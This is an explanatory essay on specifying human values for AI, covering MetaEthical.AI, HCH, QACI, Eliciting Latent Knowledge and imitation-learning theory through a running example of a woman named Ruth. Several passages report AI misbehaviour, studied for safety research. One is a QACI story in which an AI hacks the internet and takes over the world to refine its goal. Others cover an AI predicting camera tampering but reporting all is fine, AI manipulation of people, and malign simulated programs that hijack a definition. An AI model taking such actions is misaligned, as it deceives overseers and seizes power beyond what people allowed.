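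The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. Perfect emulations of those brains would probably also work in place of causal models of them. The program then works in four stages.

1. It looks for the **decision algorithm** that each brain implements. The algorithm's structure has to match the brain's causal processes and compress its behaviour well. It also has to be charitable, which in philosophy means interpreting people so that their beliefs and choices make as much sense as possible.
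2. It assigns **meanings** to the algorithm's symbols. The simplest ones refer to the person's own sensations. More complex ones combine these by logic and causation, so that a symbol might mean "the cause of this sight and that smell".
3. It **idealises** each person's values by her own higher-order criteria, which are her standards for deciding what to value and how to decide. The program simulates many ways in which her thinking could continue. Those that satisfy her criteria better count for more, as do those that are more likely and those that keep her more like herself.
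4. It **combines** people. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the program first translates everyone's values into the things in the world they refer to, then looks for something like a "center of gravity" between them.

The first stage is Ku's answer to the no-free-lunch problem. Charity counts against the anti-rational account, since Ruth would make very little sense if she always did the opposite of what she wanted. The indifferent planner fails to match her brain if her brain compares options. But an interpreter can also be too charitable. If Ruth refused the second offer because she misread the price, the interpreter might conclude that she was more attached to the trees than she was.

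The third stage would use Ruth's own standards in place of a philosopher's. Suppose she thought grudges should never affect what happens to land, but resented the county over an old parking fine. The program should give less weight to futures in which that resentment decides her answer. Ku calls changes in value that don't come from a person's own standards "distortions". A reader replied that what one person considers a bias, another considers a taste, and that much of what makes people unique is in their distortions. Ku's definition at least lets the person decide which influences count as distortions, but if Ruth had no settled view on whether grief should influence her, the program would have little basis for weighting the futures in which it does.

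A different reader questioned whether meanings are in the head at all. The spring in a thermostat opens or closes a switch, but nobody can tell whether the thermostat's goal is to warm or cool a room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku thinks people differ from thermostats because they can think of something as the cause of their sensations. The program also has a model of the outside world in which to look for that cause. An analyst with only a preserved brain would have to work out which orchard Ruth was thinking of.

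Ku's program assumes complete causal models of a brain and of the world, and nobody has either. It also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it in every case, although Ku thinks a finite approximation would do. The rest is computable in principle, but Ku jokes that the computation required may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Because the program assumes unlimited computing power, nobody can run all of it on a real brain, even a worm's. When Ku described the code, about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones.

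The proposal was precise enough for readers to find a gap in its fourth stage too. The first version ranked outcomes without recording how much better one was than another, so it gave no way to compare a middling outcome with a gamble that had a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings should cover gambles too.

### Habit, planning and reflex

MetaEthical.AI looks for one decision algorithm per brain, but brains seem to value things in several ways at once. In 2011, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan summarised an account in which three systems assign value.

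**Planning** uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead. **Habit** stores how well an action has worked before, without recording why. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and somebody poisons the cheese, habit would keep it pressing when planning would make it stop. **Reflexive valuation** draws animals towards things like food and away from threats. In experiments where food retreats when an animal approaches and comes closer when it backs away, animals still can't help approaching.

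Ruth's attachment to the orchard could involve all three. She might have planned to leave it to a niece, walked through it every evening out of habit, and felt calmer whenever she smelled the blossom. If the niece no longer wanted it, Ruth's plan would change at once, but the walks and the calm would probably continue.

Yudkowsky said he would be suspicious of keeping only the planning system, even though it looks most like a utility function and many people would disown their bad habits on reflection. Keeping only that system sounds like the right answer and would make extrapolation much easier, but somebody might then point out that love and friendship were in the other two. Evolution shaped the combined output of all three, so there is no particular reason to trust one alone. The three systems may also be less separate than the theory suggests, since people make plans that include steps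 they know only by habit.

Wanting something also differs from liking it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes research in which the two depend on distinct neural processes, so that an intervention can suppress one without the other. Choices can also be misleading. In one task, a child sees a tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the tray she does not point at. Many three-year-olds point at the five anyway, so an observer who went by their choices would conclude that they preferred two treats.

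Sotala suggests defining values as concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that carry a good or bad feeling as a result. He gives more weight to liking than to wanting, which would exclude many compulsions, but he presents this as a preliminary conjecture. This weighting might also exclude duties that Ruth accepted but never enjoyed, such as clearing her neighbours' ditches in January.

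Sotala's best argument for looking beyond choices is that people's past choices may not show what they would want in a new situation. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above her land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A list of landowners' past preferences would not have shown whether they cared about the sky or only about being left in peace below it. For the same reason, it matters why Ruth refused to sell. Young trees grown from cuttings might be a poor substitute if she cared about the trees because her husband had planted them, but they would be a good one if she mainly liked the fruit.

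### What recorded value signals predict

Researchers can already read some information about value from living brains. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) trained a program to predict monkeys' choices from the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps animals compare options. Two monkeys chose between pairs of items on a screen by looking at each item in turn and then pressing a lever. Each item was worth one to five drops of juice.

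The data came from 23 sessions, averaging about 28 neurons and 631 choices each. The program used 0.6 seconds of activity from around when the monkey saw the second item. It matched the choices it was trained on almost perfectly. It was less accurate on new choices but still beat chance, even when trained on only a fifth of a session, or about 126 choices, plus slightly altered copies of that data.

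The program also beat chance when both items were worth the same amount of juice. The rewards couldn't predict the choice in those trials, so the neurons must have carried some information about what the monkey preferred at that moment. When one item was clearly better, the monkeys chose it nearly every time, but the program's accuracy was far below 100%, so anyone who knew the juice amounts could have predicted those choices better without looking at the brain. Rouse and colleagues found that a version of the program that also took the items on offer as input made better predictions.

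Each session recorded different neurons, so the researchers had to retrain the program for each one. They also knew what the monkeys were choosing between and could repeat the choice hundreds of times. Ruth would face the county's question only once, and nobody has shown that brain signals about juice resemble those involved in weighing an orchard against a village.

Other researchers infer preferences from behaviour and check them against brain measurements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the animals' measured dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals. This is a weak relationship, accounting for only about 9% of the variation.

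An animal's rewards also change as it gets thirsty, tired or bored. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) offers a way to infer rewards that vary over time. The calculation is practical only when the world consists of separate states, such as positions in a maze, so the researchers checked the inferred rewards only in such worlds, not in freely moving mice.

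### Inferring the brain's objectives

A more ambitious plan is to identify the objectives that guide the brain's learning. Engineers train an artificial network by adjusting it to meet an objective, which is often to minimize a "loss function" that measures its errors. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, considers three ways to infer the brain's objectives.

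One approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see whose internal activity most resembles the brain's. This has taught neuroscientists a lot about vision and hearing, but it is bad at distinguishing between objectives. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Presumably both had learned useful things about language, whatever the brain's own objective was. On Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that compares networks with brain recordings, scores for vision had hardly changed in six years.

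Another way is to work backwards from dopamine. Many dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go. Leaving out any discount for delay, the standard equation is

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

where δ is the error, r is the reward, and V is how much future reward the animal expects. An analyst who knew the other terms could therefore calculate the reward:

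r = δ + V(before) − V(after)

If the neurons signal an error of 2 and the animal's expectations fall from 5 to 4, the reward was 3. If its expectations had risen from 5 to 6, the same signal would mean a reward of only 1. The analyst therefore has to estimate the expectations as well. According to the roadmap, dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals depend on the animal's internal state. The method also needs a working brain. Ruth's preserved brain releases no dopamine, so an analyst would need an emulation good enough to reproduce her dopamine signals.

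The remaining approach is to catalogue the drives that evolution built in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that about 96% of the brain learns its contents from scratch. He thinks all human motives ultimately come from relatively simple circuits in the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He would like to work out the circuits behind people's social and moral instincts and build edited versions of them into AI systems.

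This might help make an AI system kind, but it would reveal little about Ruth in particular, because most people share these drives. Her preferences also depend on what she learned. Young songbirds show how a learned standard can become a reward. A bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when it sings better than expected. The older reward circuits get their signal from brain areas that have learned what the song should sound like. Ruth's ideas about being a good neighbour might work similarly, but according to the roadmap, how people acquire such abstract rewards is an open question.

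*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that developers could screen out aggression and the pursuit of power, which seems wise for a general-purpose AI system. But a system that acts for Ruth would no longer have her preferences if developers removed the ones they disliked. For example, she may have kept the orchard because she is somewhat aggressive.

### Extracting values or asking simulated people

Some researchers would avoid reading values out of brains. Christiano's 2012 proposal instead lets a simulated person think for a very long time and uses their conclusion. Supporters like that nobody has to settle beforehand what a preference is, because the simulated person can work on that too.

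One critic called this a way of avoiding the work. If people wanted to build an AI that was friendly to the worm *C. elegans*, he argued, they would study how the worm makes decisions, work out what it values, and find a way to combine the values of many worms. They would not ask a simulated worm to solve the problem. He saw no basic reason to treat humans differently. The comparison leaves out the important fact that people, unlike worms, can think about what they ought to value.

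A defender replied that he would welcome a direct approach to the problem, but that only the indirect one looked workable so far. He wrote this before Ku's program, MetaEthical.AI, which is at least a candidate for a direct approach. Ku also objects that simulating a whole person reproduces her biases as well as her reasoning. The simulated person might get stuck in a moral blind spot, slowly go mad in strange surroundings, or become someone else. Ku would rather identify the part of the person's thinking that does the moral reasoning and extend only that.

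Ku's approach works only if its theory of moral reasoning is right. One reader preferred Christiano's approach because it relies on fewer philosophical assumptions, and worried that Ku's would be hard to correct if those assumptions were wrong. Ku accepts that the program could be brittle and proposes checks, such as testing whether its theory matches what people mean by "ought".

The two approaches are more alike than the argument suggests. Ku originally hoped to extract a person's standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this, so the program simulates many continuations of each person's thinking. Both methods simulate something like Ruth for a while, but Christiano would accept her conclusions, while Ku would use a theory to decide which of them to trust.

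If a good emulation of Ruth existed, an analyst could reasonably use both methods, extracting her values and then asking the emulation whether they seemed right. If it objected that it had never cared about the price of the land, the analyst would have found an error that no recording of her choices could reveal. The emulation could be wrong about itself, as people often are, but it could explain why it disagreed.

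## Defining values as what a simulated person would conclude

Christiano would leave Ruth to separate her values from her mistakes. If she had centuries to think and all the help she wanted, she could correct many of the mistakes herself, and an AI system could adopt her conclusion as its goal. The proposal doesn't require anyone to simulate Ruth, which nobody can do for even a day.

This is possible because a definition can specify something that nobody can compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is definite even though nobody will ever count the primes, and a standard formula gives a close estimate. Christiano hoped that a capable AI system could also estimate what a person would conclude, although no such formula exists for people.

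### The 2012 construction

Christiano believed his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. Applied to Ruth, the construction has four steps:

1. Somebody records what Ruth sees and hears, x₁, x₂, …, and what she says or types in response, y₁, y₂, ….
2. The shortest computer program that turns those inputs into those outputs becomes the mathematical model of her, M.
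3. The definition places M in a simulated setting, E, which is good for careful thought and offers ample time and computing power.
4. Whatever M finally writes down is the utility function, U.

In symbols:

M = the shortest program p for which p(x₁, …, xᵢ) = yᵢ at every step i

U = the final output of M in E

People carry out only the first step. The other three just define U, and the AI has to estimate it. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, writes U(w) for how good he would judge a world w to be after idealised reflection. The AI then chooses the action a that maximises

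E[U(w) | a]

where E[…] now means the expected value. The AI may be uncertain both about what an action will lead to and about U itself.

Suppose Ruth's system assigns a 60% chance that she would end up putting the village first and a 40% chance that she would put the orchard first. Flooding the lower field scores 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected score is 6. Refusing scores 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an expected score of 4. Offering the county a different field scores 8 either way, so the system should make that offer. It might reread her letters first, because a better estimate of U could change its choice. For the same reason, it should be cautious about actions it can't undo.

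### Considered judgment and HCH

No one has ever spent centuries thinking about a question, so we don't know whether a person's judgment would remain sound for that long. Christiano later worked out variants in which no one has to think for very long.

In one of them, Ruth spends a few days on each question and can consult an oracle, J. If she asks J another question, it immediately gives the answer she would have reached after a few days on that question with the same oracle. Let R[J] stand for all the answers she gives with J's help. J represents her considered judgment if

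J = R[J]

so that consulting her own further thoughts no longer changes her answers. At least one such J always exists, by a result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as long as J may give random answers.

Chess shows how much many short periods of thought could achieve when combined. To find out whether White can win from some position, Ruth asks J about every position White could reach in one move, and answers yes if any of them is a win for White. Each of those questions leads to others one move further on, until the game ends. Her answer is correct even though she never looks more than one move ahead. The question about flooding is harder to divide, but she could ask separately which houses would flood, whether the young trees would survive being moved, and whether her grief should count.

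A model trained to predict Ruth's answers could replace the oracle. The model answers 99% of questions. Ruth answers the other 1% herself, using the model as J, and the model is trained on her answers. If it always predicted her answers correctly, it would satisfy J = R[J].

But training on random questions would not work. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so a model could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every meaningful question. Christiano's solution was to have the model predict which questions Ruth would ask the oracle and train on those. All of this would have to happen while Ruth could still answer questions.

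The answers might still be bad. A four-year-old with such an oracle would make no more sense about economics than she does now, and an adult might not do better either. Christiano replies that adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and that a few days give them time to use the answer. He admits that some solutions of J = R[J] could be disastrous. For example, Ruth might read a text that persuades her to answer every question by repeating it. He thinks this is unlikely because she can answer some questions without help, but the risk grows if she uses J to search through a huge number of possibilities. She could have every step of her reasoning checked, but this helps only if checking removes errors faster than it adds them.

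The best-known variant comes from Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Ruth answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates her answering questions with the help of such a machine, and so on without end:

HCH(q) = Ruth's answer to q when she can consult HCH

This is nearly the same idea as considered judgment, but Christiano also uses it to define systems that engineers could train. HCHᴾ replaces the perfect imitation with the guesses of a prediction algorithm, P. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, A, looks for the answer that Ruth would score highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Christiano thinks an AI would probably act much better if it looked for the answer that the ideal HCH would score highest. But the usual methods can't train an AI to do that, because nobody can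 provide those scores.

The trainable versions can't be more capable than the algorithms inside them, and may be less capable. If Ruth refuses to rely on any answer she can't check, the system is more likely to reflect her interests, but it can do less. Christiano considers HCH the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment so far, but also "pretty problematic".

### QACI

QACI is short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, formalised it as a way of defining a goal from a single recorded exchange. If Ruth had taken part, her computer would have stored a file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, called the question. Later, perhaps at the end of the day, she would have stored another file called the answer.

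The random data identify one person at one time, because such a file would never occur twice by chance. They contain no information about her views, but the AI can learn about her in other ways, such as asking her or scanning her brain. Its goal depends on what she would have answered if the first file had instead contained a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

To make that "if" precise, Leake and Persson use a function f that splits the state of the whole world, ω, into the file b and everything else, τ:

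f(ω) = (b, τ)

A second function, g, puts the parts back together, so g(b′, τ) is the same world with a different file on the computer. The definition then applies the laws of physics to that world to get Ruth's answer. Many pairs of f and g might fit, and the simpler and faster ones get more weight. An answer counts only if it begins with a code calculated from both the question and the answer, so unrelated data are very unlikely to be mistaken for an answer.

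Ruth has only a day, but her answer can be a formula that includes another QACI question. This lets her pass her notes to a second version of herself, who starts the same day with those notes on the screen, and she can repeat this for as many days as she needs. Unlike the Ruth of the 2012 construction, she never has to enter an artificial setting, and no version of her lives through more than one of these days.

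Readers thought of many ways a chain of millions of days could go wrong. One day she might get hit by a truck, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and pass on gibberish. A defender suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 copies of her and ignoring any garbled replies. Copies would help less if somebody else built a hostile AI during one of those days and it wrote her reply, which the defender could only hope wouldn't happen.

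### What the shortest program might describe

The 2012 construction assumes that the shortest program reproducing Ruth's behaviour is a model of her. Christiano (2011) had already explained in *Hazards for formal specifications* why that program might be something else.

The obvious way to predict what Ruth types is to simulate her and her surroundings. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists three other ways: a program could simulate the whole Earth, the universe from the beginning of time, or a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Each program would then output what Ruth types. The Solomonoff prior is a rule for weighting programs that halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. It ignores running time, so a program isn't penalized for taking the time to simulate all of history.

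A simulation of everything could easily be the shorter program. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that storing the state of one human brain as a spiking network takes 8,000 terabytes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits. The laws of physics and a simple starting state might take far fewer. The program would also have to specify where Ruth is, but picking out one place among 10³⁰⁰ takes only about 1,000 bits. This comparison assumes a deterministic universe. If events involve real chance, the program must also list how they turned out, and that list could be longer than a description of her brain.

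If the shortest program describes the universe, Ruth is just some of the matter in that universe, and nobody can take her out and put her in a quiet room. Her recorded behaviour doesn't determine what such a program would output if she were somewhere else.

A simulation run by inhabitants of another universe could be worse. They might want to influence our universe, and might guess that somebody here would define an AI's goal by a shortest program. They could reproduce Ruth's behaviour faithfully for the whole recorded period and then replace her conclusion with their own. Checking their output against the recording would not reveal this, because the two would match. The definition covers every possible program, so an AI that applied it literally would have to consider this one, although it sounds far-fetched and no real machine searches through every program.

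One remedy, used by Leake and Persson, is to give less weight to functions that take longer to run. This counts heavily against simulating a universe to predict one keyboard, but it could also favour a crude model of Ruth over a faithful one. Christiano thought such changes might deal with particular hazards without solving the general problem.

Christiano later wrote that this way of modelling a person had never been necessary. If an emulation of Ruth existed, the definition could start from the emulation and avoid the search for short programs. QACI instead treats her as part of the universe from the start, though it still has to locate her within it.

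Another critic argued that even a correct method of modelling brains might fail, because a small modelling error might transform a person's moral judgments, as LSD or damage to one part of the frontal cortex can. Christiano replied that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, since a wrong model will soon make wrong predictions and observers can reject it. His reply is good for errors that show up in the recorded behaviour, but weaker for errors that would appear only after years in unfamiliar surroundings.

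### Whether an AI could use the definition

Christiano revised the construction mainly because an AI could be able to gain power in the real world but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, to a lesser degree, that the construction relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach bad or at least different conclusions.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version that uses people living in the real world. Each person chooses whom to trust with the next step, perhaps herself tomorrow if she is safe and well. That person then chooses in turn, and the chain continues into the distant future. The AI evaluates its plans by predicting what the people at the far end would think of the results.

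A helpful AI mainly has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and let them decide later how to use these. It doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues argue that any AI seeking power over the long term must already work out what would be useful to its own successors. An equally clever helpful AI should be able to do the same for people.

The plan also requires the AI to answer questions about its predictions honestly, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. It might predict that a thief will tamper with the camera but report only that the picture will look fine.

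A reader pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a future the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power without understanding such futures, so it might predict those people badly. Christiano hoped to keep the people in the chain as similar as possible to those who will really exist.

The revision is less useful for someone in Ruth's position, because somebody has to choose the next person in the chain and she died before the county wrote. She could have named a friend while she was alive. The 2012 definition could still apply to her if somebody had recorded enough of her behaviour.

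QACI still relies on a remote definition, and on the AI being careful while it works out what the definition implies. In a story explaining the plan, the AI doesn't yet know its utility function but guesses that its user would dislike it causing damage. It then very carefully hacks the internet and takes over the world to get the data and computing power for a better guess. One reader asked why anyone should expect it to be careful enough. Another worried that it would be too cautious ever to act. The story's author seems to regard the takeover as acceptable, but it shows how uncertainty about its goal can give an AI a reason to seize anything that would improve its estimates.

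If the AI made those estimates by running detailed simulations, it might create millions of people who could suffer. A reader who raised this worry about QACI suggested saving the simulated people on disk so they could live on later. The plan's defender agreed and added that the AI could instead recompute them later. All these schemes also assume that engineers can make an AI pursue a goal written as a formula, which nobody yet knows how to do.

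### Madness and manipulation along the way

A chain of people could go wrong through small mistakes in choosing whom to trust. If each daily handover had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of risk reasonable and more or less inevitable, since people already depend on their future selves in the same way, but those future selves don't usually control a powerful AI.

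Manipulation could be hard to notice even afterwards. In an example from the same report, a brilliant marketer wants more paperclips in the world. Someone watches his ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote her life to making paperclips, without seeing anything wrong in her thinking.

Their tentative solution is to compare many futures that would have looked equally good to her beforehand. If she loves paperclips only in the future with that advertisement, the AI should give her conclusion little weight. But this method could reject sound conclusions. Suppose most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad. Averaging over them would make sanity look like the result of manipulation. The AI would therefore also have to favour conditions like those people are adapted to.

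The AI itself could also manipulate people, because making them content may be easier than giving them what they want. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose having outsiders judge each possible future, so that making its inhabitants easy to please wouldn't improve its score. Those judges might be biased too. Christiano notes that people could favour whichever future seemed to be their own, or keep quiet about an early mistake because correcting it would mean they never existed. He doubts that the strong form of the proposal can work.

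The simulated Ruth of 2012 is harder to manipulate because she exists only in a definition. But she might try to work out what the AI will do, and a reader worried that its predicted behaviour could then influence what she writes, perhaps leading her to choose a U that is easy to maximise. A defender replied that her setting should take no input from the AI, at least until she knows how to study it safely. In the discussion *an argument against indirect normativity*, one participant accepted that a distant agent might also take control of the AI through blackmail, but pointed out that many other AI designs have the same weakness.

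Ruth could also mislead herself, even with no enemy involved. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that some possible worlds are terrible but look good by almost any test people would apply. If she used unlimited computing power to search every possible world for the best one, she would eventually find such worlds, and inspecting them closely might make them more attractive. She would be safer looking for a good enough world among those she understood, but she would have to know this before she started.

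### Whether there is one answer to find

Suppose Ruth stays sane and nobody manipulates her. Her conclusion may still depend on how she spends her time. Many different conditions could count as ideal for reflection. In the earlier notation, Ruth has a history h and faces the situation s. She might go through one course of reflection, r₁, that starts with the flood maps, or another, r₂, that starts with her husband's letters. Both seem reasonable, but it is possible that

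f(h + r₁, s) ≠ f(h + r₂, s)

If so, there is no single fact about what she would conclude on reflection. The 2012 construction would still define a U because it specifies one setting, but U would partly reflect the choice of setting. Yudkowsky called this problem spread.

The same difficulty affects details that look purely technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, but having felt it may be part of why they care about others who suffer. The designers also have to decide whose brain to use and how long to run the simulation, and any of these choices could change the result. The post's author would rather combine many people's views, as Yudkowsky proposed, because that seems more democratic.

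In reply, Christiano proposes letting the reflection continue until it has probably converged, so that nobody has to know in advance how people reason about values. Some of the right values may be so compelling that almost everyone would eventually find them, wherever they started. But a critic of Ku's program argued that people's moral views depend heavily on how those around them gain status, and that some people want to protect their views from further reflection. Even if Ruth settled on an answer in one setting, she might have settled on a different one in another, and nobody has watched a person reflect for long enough to know.

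An AI could treat the choice of setting as one more uncertainty and average over the reasonable ones. Leake and Persson similarly average the scores from the possible ways of locating a person, or possibly combine them with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective. Averaging still requires somebody to decide which settings are reasonable, and it doesn't remove the danger of optimising an almost correct proxy, which the blog post discusses as Goodhart's law. The post's author concludes that it would be best to avoid mathematical optimisation altogether.

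That is probably too pessimistic for decisions on which almost every version of Ruth would agree, such as not letting her neighbours drown. The county's question is less clear-cut, and her conclusion could easily depend on whether she read the flood maps or the letters first. Her system might do better to use the answer the real Ruth would have given after a few days' thought, though it would still have to predict that answer from whatever record she left.

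## Learning to imitate a person from behaviour and brain recordings

The most direct way to predict what Ruth would do is to train a model on her past actions. In imitation learning, engineers record the situations a person faced and the actions she took, then train a model to output the same actions in the same situations. Researchers call the person the demonstrator and the model the imitator. Suppose Ruth's AI system had worked alongside her for ten years and recorded every time she opened a sluice gate, answered a letter or turned down an offer. It would have a long record to learn from, but that record wouldn't include the county's question.

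### What the training measures

In each situation x, the imitator gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts it so that the actions Ruth took get high probabilities. The usual measure of error is the log loss. If Ruth took action a, the loss is

loss = log(1 / π(a | x))

where π(a | x) is the probability the imitator gave to that action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) defines the best imitator as the one with the smallest total loss over every decision in every recording. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. An imitator that gave Ruth's action a probability of 50% loses 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 99% loses 0.01. If the imitator had ruled the action out, its loss is infinite.

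The log loss is much more lenient when the imitator expects something that Ruth hardly ever does. Suppose she opens the gates during a storm once in a million decisions, and the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. Compared with a perfect imitator, its average extra loss per decision is

10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶ / 0.01) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Because the imitator gives a 1% probability to opening the gates in a storm, it gives slightly too little to everything else. It could easily make up the difference by predicting the wording of Ruth's letters slightly better. Its average score would then look excellent, but over 100 decisions it would have a 63% chance of opening the gates in a storm at least once, compared with 0.01% for Ruth.

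A tester who knew the lowest achievable loss could notice the 0.01-nat difference, but nobody knows exactly how predictable Ruth was. Averaging over what the imitator does, instead of what Ruth does, would give a larger error of 0.08 nats, or infinity if Ruth never opened the gates in a storm. Both quantities are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. To calculate the second, the tester would need Ruth's true probabilities, which the imitator was supposed to learn.

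### How errors grow over a long run

The recordings contain only situations that Ruth's own choices led to. Once the imitator is in charge, its choices lead to different situations. If it leaves a gate open one night, the field is wetter the next morning than Ruth ever let it get, and the recordings contain little evidence of what she would do. The imitator is then more likely to make another mistake.

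*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) summarises a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that limits how much error can build up when one mistake leads to others. If the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones, its total error over T decisions is at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T decisions. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 decisions, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if no mistake led to another, but the bound allows 10.

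*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to recover from its mistakes. It proves that no algorithm can avoid the growth without further assumptions, even if the algorithm can ask the demonstrator questions while it learns.

Later results depend on the kind of action. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that an imitator trained with log loss satisfies

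D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

where D measures how differently events unfold under the imitator and the demonstrator, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of a run doesn't appear. This is compatible with the earlier result, because |Π| can depend on the length. If Ruth might follow a different rule at every step, each extra step multiplies the number of candidates. Long runs are therefore much less of a problem if her habits were stable.

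The problem is worse when actions are quantities, such as how many centimetres to open a gate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a large class of algorithms the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. Even infinitely long recordings don't help. Changing the learning procedure alone cannot solve this, so *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two other changes: having the imitator commit to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore more situations.

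The county needs a single yes-or-no answer, so compounding errors matter less than the lack of similar decisions in the record. Compounding errors matter more if the system is to manage Ruth's land for another twenty years.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most theory assumes that the world restarts after each run, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. Ruth's orchard can die only once. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for a world that never restarts, in which the demonstrator stays available to answer questions. Applied to Ruth while she was well, it would work like this:

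1. The imitator starts with a large set of hypotheses, each a complete policy that Ruth might be following, and gives each one a weight.
2. Whenever Ruth makes a decision herself, the hypotheses that gave her choice a high probability gain weight. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
3. The imitator selects the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The engineer chooses α, and a smaller α lets in more hypotheses.
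4. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. It acts with those probabilities, and with whatever probability is left over it asks Ruth.

Suppose a neighbour wants to borrow the pump, and the imitator has two leading hypotheses about how Ruth would respond. One gives a 90% chance that she lends it and a 10% chance that she refuses, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, so it lends the pump with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10%, and asks Ruth with the remaining 30%. If even one leading hypothesis gives no chance of her selling the orchard, the imitator will never sell it on its own initiative.

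The paper tests the algorithm on an invented travel agent with three fussy clients. For each restaurant booking she decides on four features, such as whether the place has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't suit him. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses about her. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it queried her an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so it queried her on roughly 4% of the recommendations.

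With high probability, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's, it queries her less and less often, and events that would have been extremely unlikely with her in charge stay unlikely. These guarantees depend on her true policy staying among the leading hypotheses. If that policy starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. In the travel example α was 10⁻¹⁴, so with equal starting weights the chance was at most about 5 in a billion.

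Such a small α makes the other guarantees very weak. The theorem says that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. For the travel agent this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The run had only 32,768 steps, so the theorem would have allowed the imitator to ask every single time. Its good performance is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain it. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

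The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. One of the hypotheses must be exactly right. The paper acknowledges that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person. An engineer must choose a good α without knowing w. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so the guarantee would fail if a neighbour haggled harder with a machine than with Ruth.

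The biggest difficulty for Ruth's system is that she can no longer answer questions. Hypotheses that gave the same predictions about pumps and fences would probably give different ones about flooding the orchard, and the algorithm would then ask her. It would at least detect that her record doesn't settle the question, which an ordinary imitator can't do.

### What happens when someone adds a reward

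AI companies commonly train a language model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to make its output score higher on some reward. To stop the model from becoming too strange, they penalise it for moving away from the original predictor, as measured by KL divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail even if the people the predictor imitates would never misbehave.

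In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to acts the person would never take, especially ones that are simple to describe. It would seldom take them on its own, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward and may make them frequent.

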